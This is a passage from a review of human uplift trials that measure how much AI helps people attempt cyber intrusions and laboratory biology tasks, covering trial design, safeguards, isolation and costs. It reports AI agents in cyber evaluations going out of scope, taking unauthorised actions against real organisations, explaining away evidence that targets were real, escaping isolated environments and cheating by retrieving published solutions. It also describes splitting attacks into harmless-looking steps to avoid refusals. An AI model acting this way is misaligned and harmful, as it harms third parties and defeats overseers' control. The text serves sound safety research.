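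Flat pay gives participants little financial reason to keep trying when they get stuck. Hong and colleagues paid by the hour and added a bonus for completing the protocol. *Cyber Security Study Stage 3 Released*, from the American software company GrammaTech, describes a study that starts with a 20-minute skills test and ties rewards largely to completing objectives. Rewarding completion puts participants closer to an attacker's position, since a failed attack usually earns nothing, but it would also give people in a control arm more reason to use AI secretly. One researcher Paskov and colleagues interviewed already expects much more cheating in these trials than in drug trials, where the control group can't easily get the drug.

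The four hours of AI training in Hong and colleagues' trial covered prompting, image and document features, and handling made-up answers, but the exercises avoided the trial's own tasks. Participants still used the chatbots very differently, and their total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens.

Another interviewee expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but thought they might succeed after six months of learning about it. If so, trials with inexperienced users understate what a practised attacker could gain. The study of on-screen biology tasks may have had the opposite problem. Scale Labs, which helped run it, says that some of the biology novices who took part already had experience of evaluating models and writing prompts.

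Familiarity with AI may also make a control arm perform worse. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. People who lost access to AI after about ten minutes of help did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. A control arm of regular AI users could show the same effect, which would exaggerate the uplift. Nobody knows whether the effect would last through an eight-week laboratory trial. It seems more of a concern for Yu and colleagues' eight-hour test, since most penetration testers in their survey already use AI.

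Many volunteers also drop out. Of the 141 Meta employees who volunteered for Wan and colleagues' study, 97 were eligible, 85 got a session and 62 completed it. Hong and colleagues asked for far more time, a four-hour session every weekday for eight weeks, yet 128 of their 153 participants met the requirement to attend 35 of the 39 sessions. The main analysis counted the other 25 as failures. Since 13 of them had AI and 12 did not, this probably didn't distort the comparison much. But few people with a job could have kept to that schedule, which may help explain why most participants were undergraduates.

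### How volunteers differ from attackers

A determined attacker can study at home and keep trying for months, which should make success more likely with or without AI, but the effect on uplift is less obvious. If AI helped the novices in RAND's trial partly by motivating them, the trial may have overstated the uplift for attackers, who need less encouragement.

Persistence has the opposite effect if AI mainly helps people who work through its wrong answers and refusals. In RAND's AI arm, 40% of participants who met a refusal needed at least three follow-ups. A volunteer may give up at that point where an attacker would continue, and the trial would then understate the uplift. Understatement seems the greater risk on tasks that almost everybody fails, because too few volunteers get far enough for the AI to make a visible difference.

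Volunteers don't risk prison, so they may use a company's chatbot more freely, and gain more from it, than an attacker who fears that the company will read the conversation. This difference matters less if the attacker runs an open model on their own computer. Fear of being caught also limits the help that attackers can get from other people, and Hong and colleagues reproduced this limit by blocking messages and forum posts in both arms. An attacker bold enough to question experts under a false pretext would do better without AI than the study's control arm did, and would probably gain less from AI.

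Participants in the laboratory trials worked alone, but real attackers may divide the work. Researchers can compare teams instead. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, 527 teams played attackers and 67 experts judged them.

Hong and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much teamwork could matter. Suppose that people from the same arm form random teams of three, and that a team succeeds if at least one member completed cloning and at least one produced virus. Let $n$ be the number of people in the arm, $c$ the number who completed cloning, $v$ the number who produced virus, and $e$ the number who did at least one of these. The chance that a team succeeds is

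$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{3} + \binom{n-v}{3} - \binom{n-e}{3}}{\binom{n}{3}}$$

In the control arm, $n = 76$, $c = 14$, $v = 9$ and $e = 18$, which gives an estimated team success rate of 22%. In the AI arm, $n = 77$, $c = 12$, $v = 14$ and $e = 22$, which also gives 22%. Only 5% to 7% of individuals completed the core sequence, so teams would succeed three or four times as often as individuals, but AI would not raise the teams' success rate. The calculation ignores what team members might teach one another and the risk that one of them reveals the plan.

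Self-selection limits who the results of a randomised trial apply to, but it doesn't make the arms unequal, because people volunteer before they know which arm they will be in. People who sign up for a study of AI may be unusually keen on it, so the trial could overstate the uplift for everyone else. Skilled testers who refuse to work without AI may decline to take part, as some of METR's developers did, which would lower the estimate.

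### Novices or experts

Some people think that trials should concentrate on novices because there are so many of them. The number of extra successful attackers that AI creates in a group is

$$N \times r \times (p_1 - p_0)$$

where $N$ is the size of the group, $r$ is the share who would attempt an attack, and $p_1 - p_0$ is the uplift.

Suppose a country has 200 million novices and 200,000 experts, and one person in a million in each group would attempt an attack. On average, 200 novices and 0.2 experts would try. If AI doubled the experts' chance of success from 30% to 60%, it would add 0.06 successful attackers. Raising the novices' chance by 0.03 percentage points would add as many.

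This is a good reason to worry about novices, but it also means that a trial of novices can rule out little. If AI raises the success rate by 0.03 percentage points, researchers would have to give it to more than 3,000 people to expect one extra success.

The assumption that novices and experts are equally likely to attack is also doubtful. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons, had members with graduate degrees in science. American investigators blamed the anthrax letters of 2001 on a senior biodefence researcher. Such cases may exaggerate the role of experts, though, because failed attempts by untrained people can easily go unnoticed.

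The case for testing experts is that they come closest to success. They know what to ask, and an experienced biologist would probably have spotted some of the wrong advice that Rodriguez and colleagues found in the chatbots' answers to Active Site's novices. AI may therefore help experts with dangerous work well before it helps novices, and a company that waits for novices to succeed would learn of the danger late.

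That argument is convincing about timing, but people who can already do the whole task have little to gain from AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points to experts in adjacent fields, who may use AI to bridge gaps in their knowledge. These experts seem the most useful group to test next, because they have enough skill to avoid the floor effect that spoiled Active Site's main comparison but still lack knowledge that AI could supply.

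A review of the literature in May 2026 found no laboratory trial with experienced participants. The system cards, or safety documents, that AI developers publish with new models describe trials with experts, but these experts write plans and don't carry them out. In the computer intrusion trials, Yu and colleagues gave practitioners an agent, while RAND gave less skilled people chatbots, so these trials also don't show which group gains more from AI.

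Experts are hard to recruit because there are few of them and their time is expensive. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues about using law students in a study because practising lawyers cost too much. Few working biologists could keep to a schedule like Active Site's. Experts also vary more than novices. A technician who handles cells every day and a professor who last did so ten years ago could both qualify but might perform very differently. Using each expert as their own control would reduce this problem, but only with tasks they had not already mastered.

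### Simulated novices

Some researchers avoid recruiting novices by simulating what a novice would ask. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues chose eight hacking tasks within reach of low-skilled attackers, split each into steps that look harmless on their own, and gave these steps to ten AI models. The models rarely refused, and most produced functionally complete code.

This is a useful test of safeguards, because it shows that a model may help with an attack in pieces even if it recognises the danger when asked separately to assess it. It is a poor substitute for a novice, because experts had already checked that the steps were feasible. A novice would have to think of the steps, put them in a workable order and notice when one had failed. The benchmark therefore measures how a model helps someone who already has a good plan.

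Che and colleagues also ran a study in which 38 human novices made 101 attempts at the tasks. With AI-generated code, they got 0.88 steps further on average than with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). A second analysis, which compared results task by task, estimated a 59% chance that a randomly chosen person with the code would do better than one without it. Its confidence interval, 46% to 72%, includes the 50% expected if the code made no difference. Together, these are moderate evidence that AI helped novices get further. But an average gain of less than one step is much less alarming than the benchmark result, in which most models supplied complete code.

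Weaker performers seemed to benefit most. Among people who worked both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. Part of this could be regression to the mean. If the ranking depended on unassisted attempts, some people near the bottom had done badly by chance and would have improved on their next attempt anyway.

Another option is to have an AI model play the novice. Paskov and colleagues think such simulations could expose flaws in a trial's design cheaply, but warn that simulated participants may not behave like people. For instance, a model might use a technical term that no novice knows, and it won't get bored or lose confidence after a failed attempt. Simulations could still help researchers decide which tasks are worth a human trial. If a model can't give useful answers even to requests that an expert has checked,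 novices are unlikely to get much help from it.

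## Task realism and safety limits

Researchers can't ask volunteers to break into a real bank or make a dangerous virus, so the tasks in a trial are substitutes, just as the participants are. A realistic substitute requires the same skills as a real attack, presents the same obstacles, allows the same time and resources, and has the same standard of success. A task can meet some of these criteria and miss others.

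| | CTF attack chains (Aguirre and colleagues) | Open-ended network (Yu and colleagues) | Surrogate laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | Finding and using weaknesses, with successive questions as a guide | The same, plus choosing targets and judging evidence | Handling cells and liquids, choosing materials, working out what went wrong |
| Obstacles | Technical problems on passive machines | Technical problems, a firewall and a web filter | Failed experiments and unfamiliar equipment |
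| Time | Eight hours | Eight hours | Eight weeks of four-hour sessions |
| Resources | AI arm: several commercial chatbots | A prepared attack machine; AI arm: one coding agent | A fully equipped laboratory; AI arm: several chatbots |
| Standard of success | Correct answers | Demonstrated weaknesses, rated by experts | Products that meet measured thresholds |

The open-ended network is the more realistic test of an intruder's skills, because nobody told the testers which machine to look at next. But they had only one working day, and a real intruder may take weeks. The laboratory trial had a much more realistic timescale, but participants found everything they needed in the building.

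Realism is also difficult to combine with a controlled experiment. *Challenges and Solutions in Using Virtual Testbeds to Study Hacker Cognitive Constraints* describes simulated networks built for five studies of human hackers. The researchers needed tasks that people could finish in the time available and enough variety that nobody could reuse what they had learned in an earlier session, neither of which a real network provides.

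### Stages that trials leave out

None of the three trials reports a live security team, and participants had no reason to hide what they were doing. Hong and colleagues also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory. These omissions make success easier in both arms but don't necessarily distort the measured uplift.

Suppose that a trial finds success rates of $p_0$ without AI and $p_1$ with it, and that a real attacker must also get through a stage that the trial left out. If the chance of getting through that stage is $a_0$ without AI and $a_1$ with it, the real ratio is

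$$\frac{a_1\,p_1}{a_0\,p_0}$$

A trial might leave out the stage of getting materials and find success rates of 10% without AI and 40% with it. If one attacker in five can get the materials, with or without AI, the success rates for the whole task are 2% and 8%. The ratio is still four, but the difference shrinks from 30 percentage points to 6. If AI doubled the chance of getting the materials, the ratio would be eight. These calculations assume that people who can get the materials are as good at the rest of the task as anyone else.

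A stage missing from a trial matters if AI would change people's chances of getting through it. A chatbot could plausibly help a novice work out what equipment to buy, but it can't supply the money or persuade a cautious seller. Active Site's trial provides no evidence on how much this help would matter given those limits.

Intrusion tests can also leave out the beginning of an attack. The attack chains in AISI's cyber ranges start with the attacker having initial access to the network. Yu and colleagues' testers had to gain that access from outside, so their trial covers more of the attack.

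The need to stay hidden could change the estimated uplift much more. Suppose defenders notice 2% of an intruder's conspicuous actions and throw the intruder out as soon as they notice one. An operator who takes 50 such actions has a 36% chance of escaping notice ($0.98^{50}$). If an agent takes 200 on the operator's behalf, the chance is below 2%.

In the trial by Yu and colleagues, 15% of unassisted testers and 65% of those with AI reached the internal network. With these invented detection rates, the figures would fall to about 5% and 1%, and using the agent would seriously disadvantage testers. The effect could also go the other way if an agent can work quietly when told to, or finish before anyone reacts. We can't tell from a trial on an undefended network which would happen.

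### Adding active defenders

RAND's researchers argue for active defenders mainly because the simpler tests are losing their value. Sperisen and colleagues think CTFs may be approaching saturation, where models run into a ceiling effect. They expect the same soon for cyber ranges of passive, vulnerable machines. A defended network would be harder and would also test whether an attacker can adapt when somebody responds.

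Human defenders would add a lot to the cost of a trial. Two defenders in each of the 157 eight-hour sessions in RAND's trial would have added more than 2,500 person-hours. RAND would also have had to find defenders of similar ability.

AI defenders might be a cheaper option for these trials than human ones. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an attacking agent on the same simulated networks with and without defending agents, which secured machines, watched for intrusions and responded to them. There were no human participants. On two networks, one of six machines and one of 30, the attacker captured every flag when nobody was defending and none against the most effective defence. On a simulated company network, a defender cut the number of compromised machines by 45% and slowed the attacker's progress to about a third.

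Results on the company network also depended heavily on which model defended it. A smaller model detected the attacker ten times faster than the stronger one, but it failed to change compromised passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. Researchers who had used only the smaller model might have concluded that active defence makes no difference.

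These experiments don't isolate the effect of catching an intruder, because the defenders also closed weaknesses. A company could close some of those weaknesses before an attack, without anyone monitoring the network. Some of the researchers work for a security company or for the firm that supplied some of the networks, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion that static ranges are no longer enough.

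Still, AI defenders would suit a hands-on trial well. Every participant could face the same model with the same instructions, and fatigue wouldn't affect it between the first session and the last. Another advantage, according to Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, is that attackers and defenders would improve together, so the test would stay difficult. But that would also make danger harder to measure. If an attacker's success rate stayed at 40% for three years because both sides had improved, attacks on companies that had not updated their defences could have become far easier. Researchers could avoid this by testing each new attacker against one fixed version of the defender as well as the latest one.

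A simpler change would be to penalise actions that would trigger security alerts, which AISI notes its ranges don't do. Researchers could install ordinary detection software and end an attempt after a set number of alarms. This would reward caution without requiring a security team, though it wouldn't test how an operator copes with an opponent who changes tactics. The technology news site The Decoder reports that AISI has been building evaluations with active defences, but AISI's hardest published range, Zero Energy, still had nobody watching the network.

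### Harmless surrogates

A surrogate task is a harmless task that needs the same skills as a harmful one. In Active Site's trial, the researchers made the five tasks biologically unconnected so that nobody could combine their products into anything dangerous. They also used cells that had tested negative for human pathogens, a virus that doesn't cause disease, and RNA from an unrelated, harmless source.

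Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their cloning task was simpler than real cloning and that participants never had to connect the steps. Active Site's participants started virus production with DNA that the researchers had supplied. Keeping the steps separate probably made the work easier than a real project. When steps are connected, a slightly faulty product from one can ruin the next, perhaps weeks later, and the person has to work out which step was at fault.

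Other conditions, such as the bans on studying at home and asking experts, made the tasks harder. When the researchers lowered the target for virus production, they based the new one on what their own staff could achieve. Testing skilled people is a sensible check, because a surrogate that professionals often fail is a poor measure of novices. But this check can't show that the surrogate is as hard as the harmful task. The most direct test would be to have people do both tasks, but the surrogate is meant to avoid having anyone do the harmful one.

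Even a surrogate of exactly the right difficulty could give a wrong estimate of uplift. Harmless techniques are often well documented, so a model may give better advice about them than about the dangerous version, which would inflate the measured uplift. But people without AI can find the same documents and videos, which would reduce it. Researchers could test this by comparing the uplift on two harmless tasks of similar difficulty, one common and one obscure.

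### What participants learn

A trial that teaches novices laboratory skills or hacking could leave some of them better able to do harm. By the end of Active Site's trial, 95 of the 153 participants had succeeded at cell culture and 26 at cloning. Hong and colleagues list eligibility rules for age, availability, English and laboratory experience, but no background checks.

The added risk still seems small because many biology students learn these skills, and the participants practised them separately, on harmless materials and without a teacher.

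The AI arm also had temporary access to models without their usual filters, which could be a greater concern than the bench skills. To limit this risk, the researchers provided the models only on study devices during study hours and recorded what participants did with them, so any question about a real pathogen would have been recorded.

Computer intrusion trials need different precautions, because a participant can use the same skills from home the next day. But hacking exercises are a standard part of security education, and anyone can enter a public competition, so a novice who spends eight hours on RAND's challenges probably learns little that they couldn't learn elsewhere. If they also learn which rewordings get a chatbot to answer after a refusal, that knowledge could be more useful for an attack than the exercise. Researchers can report such weaknesses to the chatbot's developers and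 leave the wording out of their publications.

### Ethics review and restricted publication

Ethics boards, which review the risks to participants before a trial starts, approved both Active Site's trial and the one by Yu and colleagues. Participants in both could withdraw without penalty. Yu and colleagues also told testers that the study would record their screens and conversations with the AI, and they restrict the raw data to the research team. This restriction is reasonable because a recording of someone breaking into a network could embarrass that person or damage their career.

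Ethics review usually focuses on participants, so it may not cover the risk that a published result helps an attacker. Hong and colleagues set up a separate advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security, which assessed the risks of publishing and approved it. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on the board. One of these funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, so the companies whose models were tested had some indirect influence over whether the results were published.

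There are good reasons to think that having funders' representatives on the board did not distort the results. The researchers registered the main outcome in advance, published their analysis code, and say that the funders had no authority over the design. A board without those representatives would still have been more convincing, particularly if the trial had found a large uplift.

Restricting publication makes mistakes harder for outsiders to find and correct. For example, other researchers discovered the misleading count of correct choices in Active Site's cloning task only because they could read the chat transcripts and notebooks.

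Active Site used harmless surrogate tasks, so its researchers could publish what each task involved and how they judged success. AISI gives far less detail about its high-risk laboratory tasks. A more dangerous task may therefore be closer to the real threat but give readers less reason to trust the result.

Vetted outsiders could check the parts of a trial that are withheld from the public. After Claude models entered outside systems during tests in 2026, Anthropic signed an agreement that gives METR access to transcripts and lets employees share confidential information with it. Under a similar agreement, one or two independent teams could inspect a laboratory trial's task, data and scoring, then publish their verdict without the dangerous details.

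### Refusals as part of the design

Most commercial models refuse some dangerous requests, and researchers have to decide whether to leave these safeguards in place. Aguirre and colleagues left them on in RAND's trial. Half of the AI arm met a refusal, and 40% of those participants (about 16 people, or a fifth of the arm) needed at least three follow-ups. The researchers say that refusals made participants less efficient, but they don't estimate how much greater the uplift would have been without them.

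| Trial | Safeguards | What the uplift estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre and colleagues | The products' usual safeguards | What an ordinary customer gains |
| Hong and colleagues | Safety classifiers switched off | What a person gains when those filters are absent or fail |
| Yu and colleagues | A model chosen because it rarely interrupts authorised testing | What a tester gains from a permissive model |

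A company deciding whether its current safeguards are good enough needs the first kind of estimate. The other two are more useful for judging what would happen if somebody stole the model, reliably bypassed its filters or used an open model with few restrictions. It would be a mistake to treat RAND's small uplift as evidence about an unrestricted model, or Active Site's as evidence about the product on sale.

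Switching off safety classifiers, the separate filters that screen requests or answers, doesn't necessarily remove every safeguard, because the model itself may also have been trained to refuse. Active Site's participants could therefore still have met refusals, although a model is unlikely to refuse a harmless task. A harmless surrogate task is also a poor test of safeguards, because a model that helps someone grow harmless cells might still refuse to help with a dangerous virus.

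Hacking exercises look like attacks, so an AI may refuse to help with them. A participant can truthfully explain that the target is a practice machine, but an attacker could make the same claim about a real target. Researchers should record what participants say about their purpose, because the number of refusals in a trial depends partly on it.

To measure what safeguards achieve, a trial needs three arms: no AI, AI with safeguards and AI without them. Suppose the success rates in these arms are 10%, 25% and 40%. The unrestricted model adds 30 percentage points and the safeguarded one adds 15, so the safeguards remove half of the uplift. This design would need more participants than a two-arm trial because it has to detect the smaller differences between neighbouring arms.

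### Isolation by the network, not by instructions

Computer intrusion trials usually take place on an isolated network, where participants can attack machines without affecting anyone outside. Isolation makes the trials somewhat less realistic, because a real intruder may be more careful for fear of crashing a hospital's computers or alerting the police. But without isolation, a mistake could harm people who never agreed to take part.

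In 2026, several organisations found that their test isolation had failed or that they had not isolated their tests at all. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. By September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident. The four incidents involved four models and seven runs, all on CTF exercises built by the same outside partner and all without a human operator.

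The prompts included a statement that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were in scope. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

Falsely telling a model that its environment is isolated may be worse than telling it nothing, because a model that believes it is in a simulation can explain away anything that looks real. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated despite clear evidence that they weren't. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic re-ran parts of the session.

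Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, and later concluded that the models had also behaved recklessly and interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing. Both explanations matter for trial design, because an open connection made the intrusions possible and researchers can't rely on a model's judgement to prevent them.

Better instructions would probably help, but not enough. Anthropic later built simulated exercises in which the stated scope contained no solution. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary tests because an automated auditor was trying to provoke misbehaviour. The newer models also acted harmfully only after writing that the situation was fake. Even so, the rates are far too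 high for a trial whose safety depends on the model following its instructions.

AISI's case was different because it had deliberately left internet access on so that agents could download tools, as a capable human attacker could. Its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes 122 runs of a cyber exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took unsanctioned actions directed at real people or organisations. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that several cases came close to causing it.

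Ten runs in 122 is about 8%. If 20 operators in a trial each used an agent with that failure rate and an open connection, the chance of at least one such incident would be

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{10}{122}\right)^{20} \approx 82\%$$

The figure for a human trial could be much lower, because an operator might intervene and because almost all of the unsanctioned actions came from one model. But operators don't reliably stop such actions. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, most people with an agent went out of scope at least once. One instruction can start a long series of commands on several machines, and a person can't check each command in time.

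Yu and colleagues therefore recommend enforcing the scope technically. All traffic from the attack machine would pass through a gateway that blocks every address not on a permitted list. If the agent tries to contact an outside company, the connection fails, even if the agent has classified the address as in scope and the operator has approved the action. Before the first session, the researchers should try to reach an outside address from the attack machine, because a misconfigured gateway can look the same as a working one until someone tests it.

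A commercial AI agent needs to reach the company that runs the model, so a trial that uses one can't cut every connection. The gateway can allow only that service. Participants who need a search engine can use a separate computer with no link to the attack machine, and researchers can keep local copies of common tools. The trial is still somewhat less realistic, because a real attacker could download a rare tool that the researchers hadn't thought of.

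Isolation can also fail against a capable agent. According to Anthropic's July report, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Researchers therefore need to monitor tests as they run. AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic three days after the behaviour began, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. The fourth incident that Anthropic found took place in January, but nobody noticed it until August. An initial search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it.

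AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, and is introducing monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions immediately. It also checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. In some of its runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to treat going beyond the task as the only way to succeed, although agents also misbehaved in runs without that fault.

Closing the internet connection can make a trial safer and its results more accurate. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues saw agents retrieve published solutions to the exercises, and AISI has reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent that looks up the solution to a practice network may appear able to break into a real network, which has no published solution.

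## How many trials exist, what they cost and how they are used

Researchers have published very few trials in which people attempt an intrusion or laboratory task both with and without AI. Five give enough detail to compare, and together they tested 422 people.

| Trial | Published | Field | Participants | Number | AI | Random assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 2024 | Intrusion | Meta staff, half of them experienced in offensive security | 62 | Chatbot | No |
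| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* | 2025 | Laboratory biology | Los Alamos staff with no experience of laboratory biology | 10 | Chatbot | Yes |
| Active Site | 2026 | Laboratory biology | Novices | 153 | Chatbots | Yes |
| Aguirre and colleagues | 2026 | Intrusion | Novices and more technical people | 157 | Chatbots | Yes |
| Yu and colleagues | 2026 | Intrusion | People with penetration testing experience | 40 | Agent | Yes, within pairs |

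A few other studies are similar, but too little detail has been published about Anthropic's eight-person laboratory trial and AISI's internal laboratory studies to allow a comparison. Che and colleagues studied 38 novices who worked with AI-generated code, so their study provides less evidence about how people use a chatbot or an agent.

The five trials cover only some combinations of skill and AI:

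| | Intrusion with a chatbot | Intrusion with an agent | Laboratory work with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | Meta (not randomised), RAND | No public trial found | Los Alamos, Active Site |
| People with some relevant skill | RAND | No public trial found | No public trial found |
| Experienced practitioners | Meta (not randomised) | Yu and colleagues | No public trial found |

The most urgent gap is probably the lack of trials of novices using agents. RAND's re-test suggests that the uplift for novices could be very large, but we found no public trial that randomly assigned them to attempt intrusions with or without an agent. Schachner and Wachter followed a single beginner. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* had 41 participants, and agents attempted the same challenges alone. The study can compare assisted people with agents, but it can't measure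 uplift because every participant received an account for the AI assistant.

The missing laboratory trials of experts may matter as much, but experts are hard to recruit.

### Why there are so few

Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to Luca Righetti's February 2026 post for METR. The team had to design and pilot the tasks, get ethics approval and recruit the participants before the eight weeks of laboratory work could begin. Four leading AI models came out while the trial was running.

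The trial cost about $12,400 per participant, but Righetti doesn't think money is the main barrier. He compares the trial with two well-known sets of biology questions, which cost an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Unlike with a trial, researchers can rerun a question set on each new model. But models now overtake experts on most question sets within months, which makes the sets less useful.

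He thinks the main barrier is a shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can run the operation. The Los Alamos researchers say that somebody has to observe participants directly to collect data and keep them safe. Active Site scheduled 39 four-hour sessions for each of 153 people, or almost 24,000 hours of laboratory time. There was also a lot to analyse afterwards, and Rodriguez and colleagues published their study of the chatbots' wrong advice about 15 months after the last session.

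Righetti's post advertises jobs at Active Site, so he has a reason to emphasise hiring. His explanation is still plausible, because intrusion trials are also rare even though their participants can cost very little. Yu and colleagues paid their 40 testers about $6,000 in total, excluding the work of building the network and checking more than 500 candidate findings.

Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so Righetti suggests testing several models together. This saves money but makes each comparison less precise unless the trial recruits more people. If Active Site had split its participants into three arms of 51, and 6% succeeded without AI, a model would have had to raise the success rate to about 23% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With 75 people per arm, about 19% would have been enough.

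### What companies use instead

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that human uplift studies increasingly inform decisions about releasing and governing advanced AI. But the studies companies run before a release mostly test planning. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, found in *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) that Anthropic was the only one of seven AI companies to have reported a human uplift trial by July 2025. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons. The count probably covers only recent models, because OpenAI and Meta had both published human studies in 2024.

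Anthropic was still using trials based on written work in April 2026. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists two uplift trials, one on a virology protocol and one on catastrophic scenarios, alongside red-teaming and automated tests. Such trials are much quicker than laboratory work, but the company has to guess how many people with a good plan could carry it out.

Estimates of uplift matter because companies set thresholds in terms of it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 considers whether the model could significantly help somebody with a basic technical background, and acknowledges some uncertainty. Anthropic released the model in two versions, and Fable, the one for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. An estimate of uplift can therefore influence whether a company releases a model,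 which safeguards the model needs, and who can use it without them.

### A trial every six months

Companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. Righetti accepts that they can't run a large trial for every model. In the METR post, he proposes that companies keep running quick tests on each model while a separate team runs in-depth trials, perhaps twice a year at first. AI companies could pool the funding, or government institutes could run the trials.

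The trials would help companies interpret the quick tests. Suppose a model scores 70% on a set of laboratory questions and gives novices almost no uplift in a trial. If the company's next model scored 72%, the company would have some reason to expect a similar result. If the next model scored 95%, the old trial would provide little evidence about its uplift, and the company would need to be more careful until the next trial.

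Righetti's proposal assumes that a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release, for example by adding filters or restricting access if a trial finds dangerous uplift three months later. Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. He says the assumption fails when a company can't reverse the release, when the possible harm is too great to accept even briefly, or when the next trial is too far away.

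Open-weight models are the clearest case of a release that can't be reversed, because anyone can download a copy and run it on their own machine. AISI points out that users can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals and switch off any separate monitoring. The developer can't fix a weakness in copies it no longer controls. Evidence that arrives after release can still help other people prepare, but it comes too late for the developer to contain the model.

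Trials of closed models could still give some warning of what open models will soon be able to do. In December 2025, AISI put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, citing external data. If a trial produces results three months after a closed model's release, governments and developers may have one to five months before an open model reaches the same general level. If the results take a year, the open model will probably arrive first.

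Even with a closed model, tightening safeguards can't take back advice people have already received. The company also needs safeguards that are ready to use. Righetti says recent filters for dangerous biology and chemistry requests probably took teams of engineers months to build, so he wants companies to develop such filters before a trial shows they are necessary. By starting early, companies could also have time to make the filters block fewer legitimate scientific questions.

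### What forecasters expected

Before the results of Active Site's trial were known, Parry and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute had 77 people predict what share of participants in each arm would complete the core sequence. The respondents were 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
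|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians were between those of the other two groups. Virologists were furthest from the results, mainly because they greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed without AI. The gap between their two medians was 10 percentage points, only slightly more than the superforecasters' 8. The virologists may have underestimated how hard their own work is for a beginner. But the groups were small and the differences between them weren't statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that superforecasters are better than virologists at predicting such trials.

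Parry and colleagues also asked respondents to estimate the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and the middle half of answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%. Three months later, 65 of the respondents learned the trial's results and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

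Respondents also considered a hypothetical 2026 repeat of the trial in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Given this fivefold uplift, their median estimate of the outbreak risk slightly more than doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%.

It makes sense that the risk rises by less than the uplift. Laboratory accidents and attacks by trained scientists don't depend on whether a novice can use a chatbot. Suppose a share $s$ of the risk is proportional to novices' success rate and the rest stays the same. Then a fivefold uplift changes the total risk by a factor of

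$$(1-s) + 5s = \frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 2.33$$

which gives $s \approx 1/3$. With a success rate of 50%, ten times the original 5%, the same calculation gives a risk of about 1.2%. The respondents' median for that case was 1.3%. As a group, they therefore answered roughly as if novices' practical skill limited a third of the risk.

These are still opinions about a rare event, and nobody can check them against a record of similar outbreaks. The estimates moved closer together in the second survey, but the respondents had by then seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial's results, so the trial may not be the only reason for the agreement.

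If the estimates are roughly right, trials are cheap compared with the expected damage. An extra 0.4 percentage points of risk of $1 trillion in damage is an expected loss of $4 billion in one year, about 2,000 times the cost of Active Site's trial. A trial would reduce that loss only if somebody acted on the result.

Respondents didn't expect a fivefold uplift soon. After learning the results, they predicted that 7% of the AI arm would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Parry and colleagues caution that AI benchmark scores have often risen faster than forecasters expected.

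### From uplift to expected harm

A trial estimates how much AI changes people's chance of success. To estimate the resulting harm, researchers also need to know how many people would attack, how often, and how much damage they would do. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, combine these factors for nine types of cyberattack. In simplified form, the expected harm per year is

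$$H = N \times f \times P \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of attackers, $f$ is the number of attempts each makes in a year, $P$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $D$ is the damage from a successful attack.

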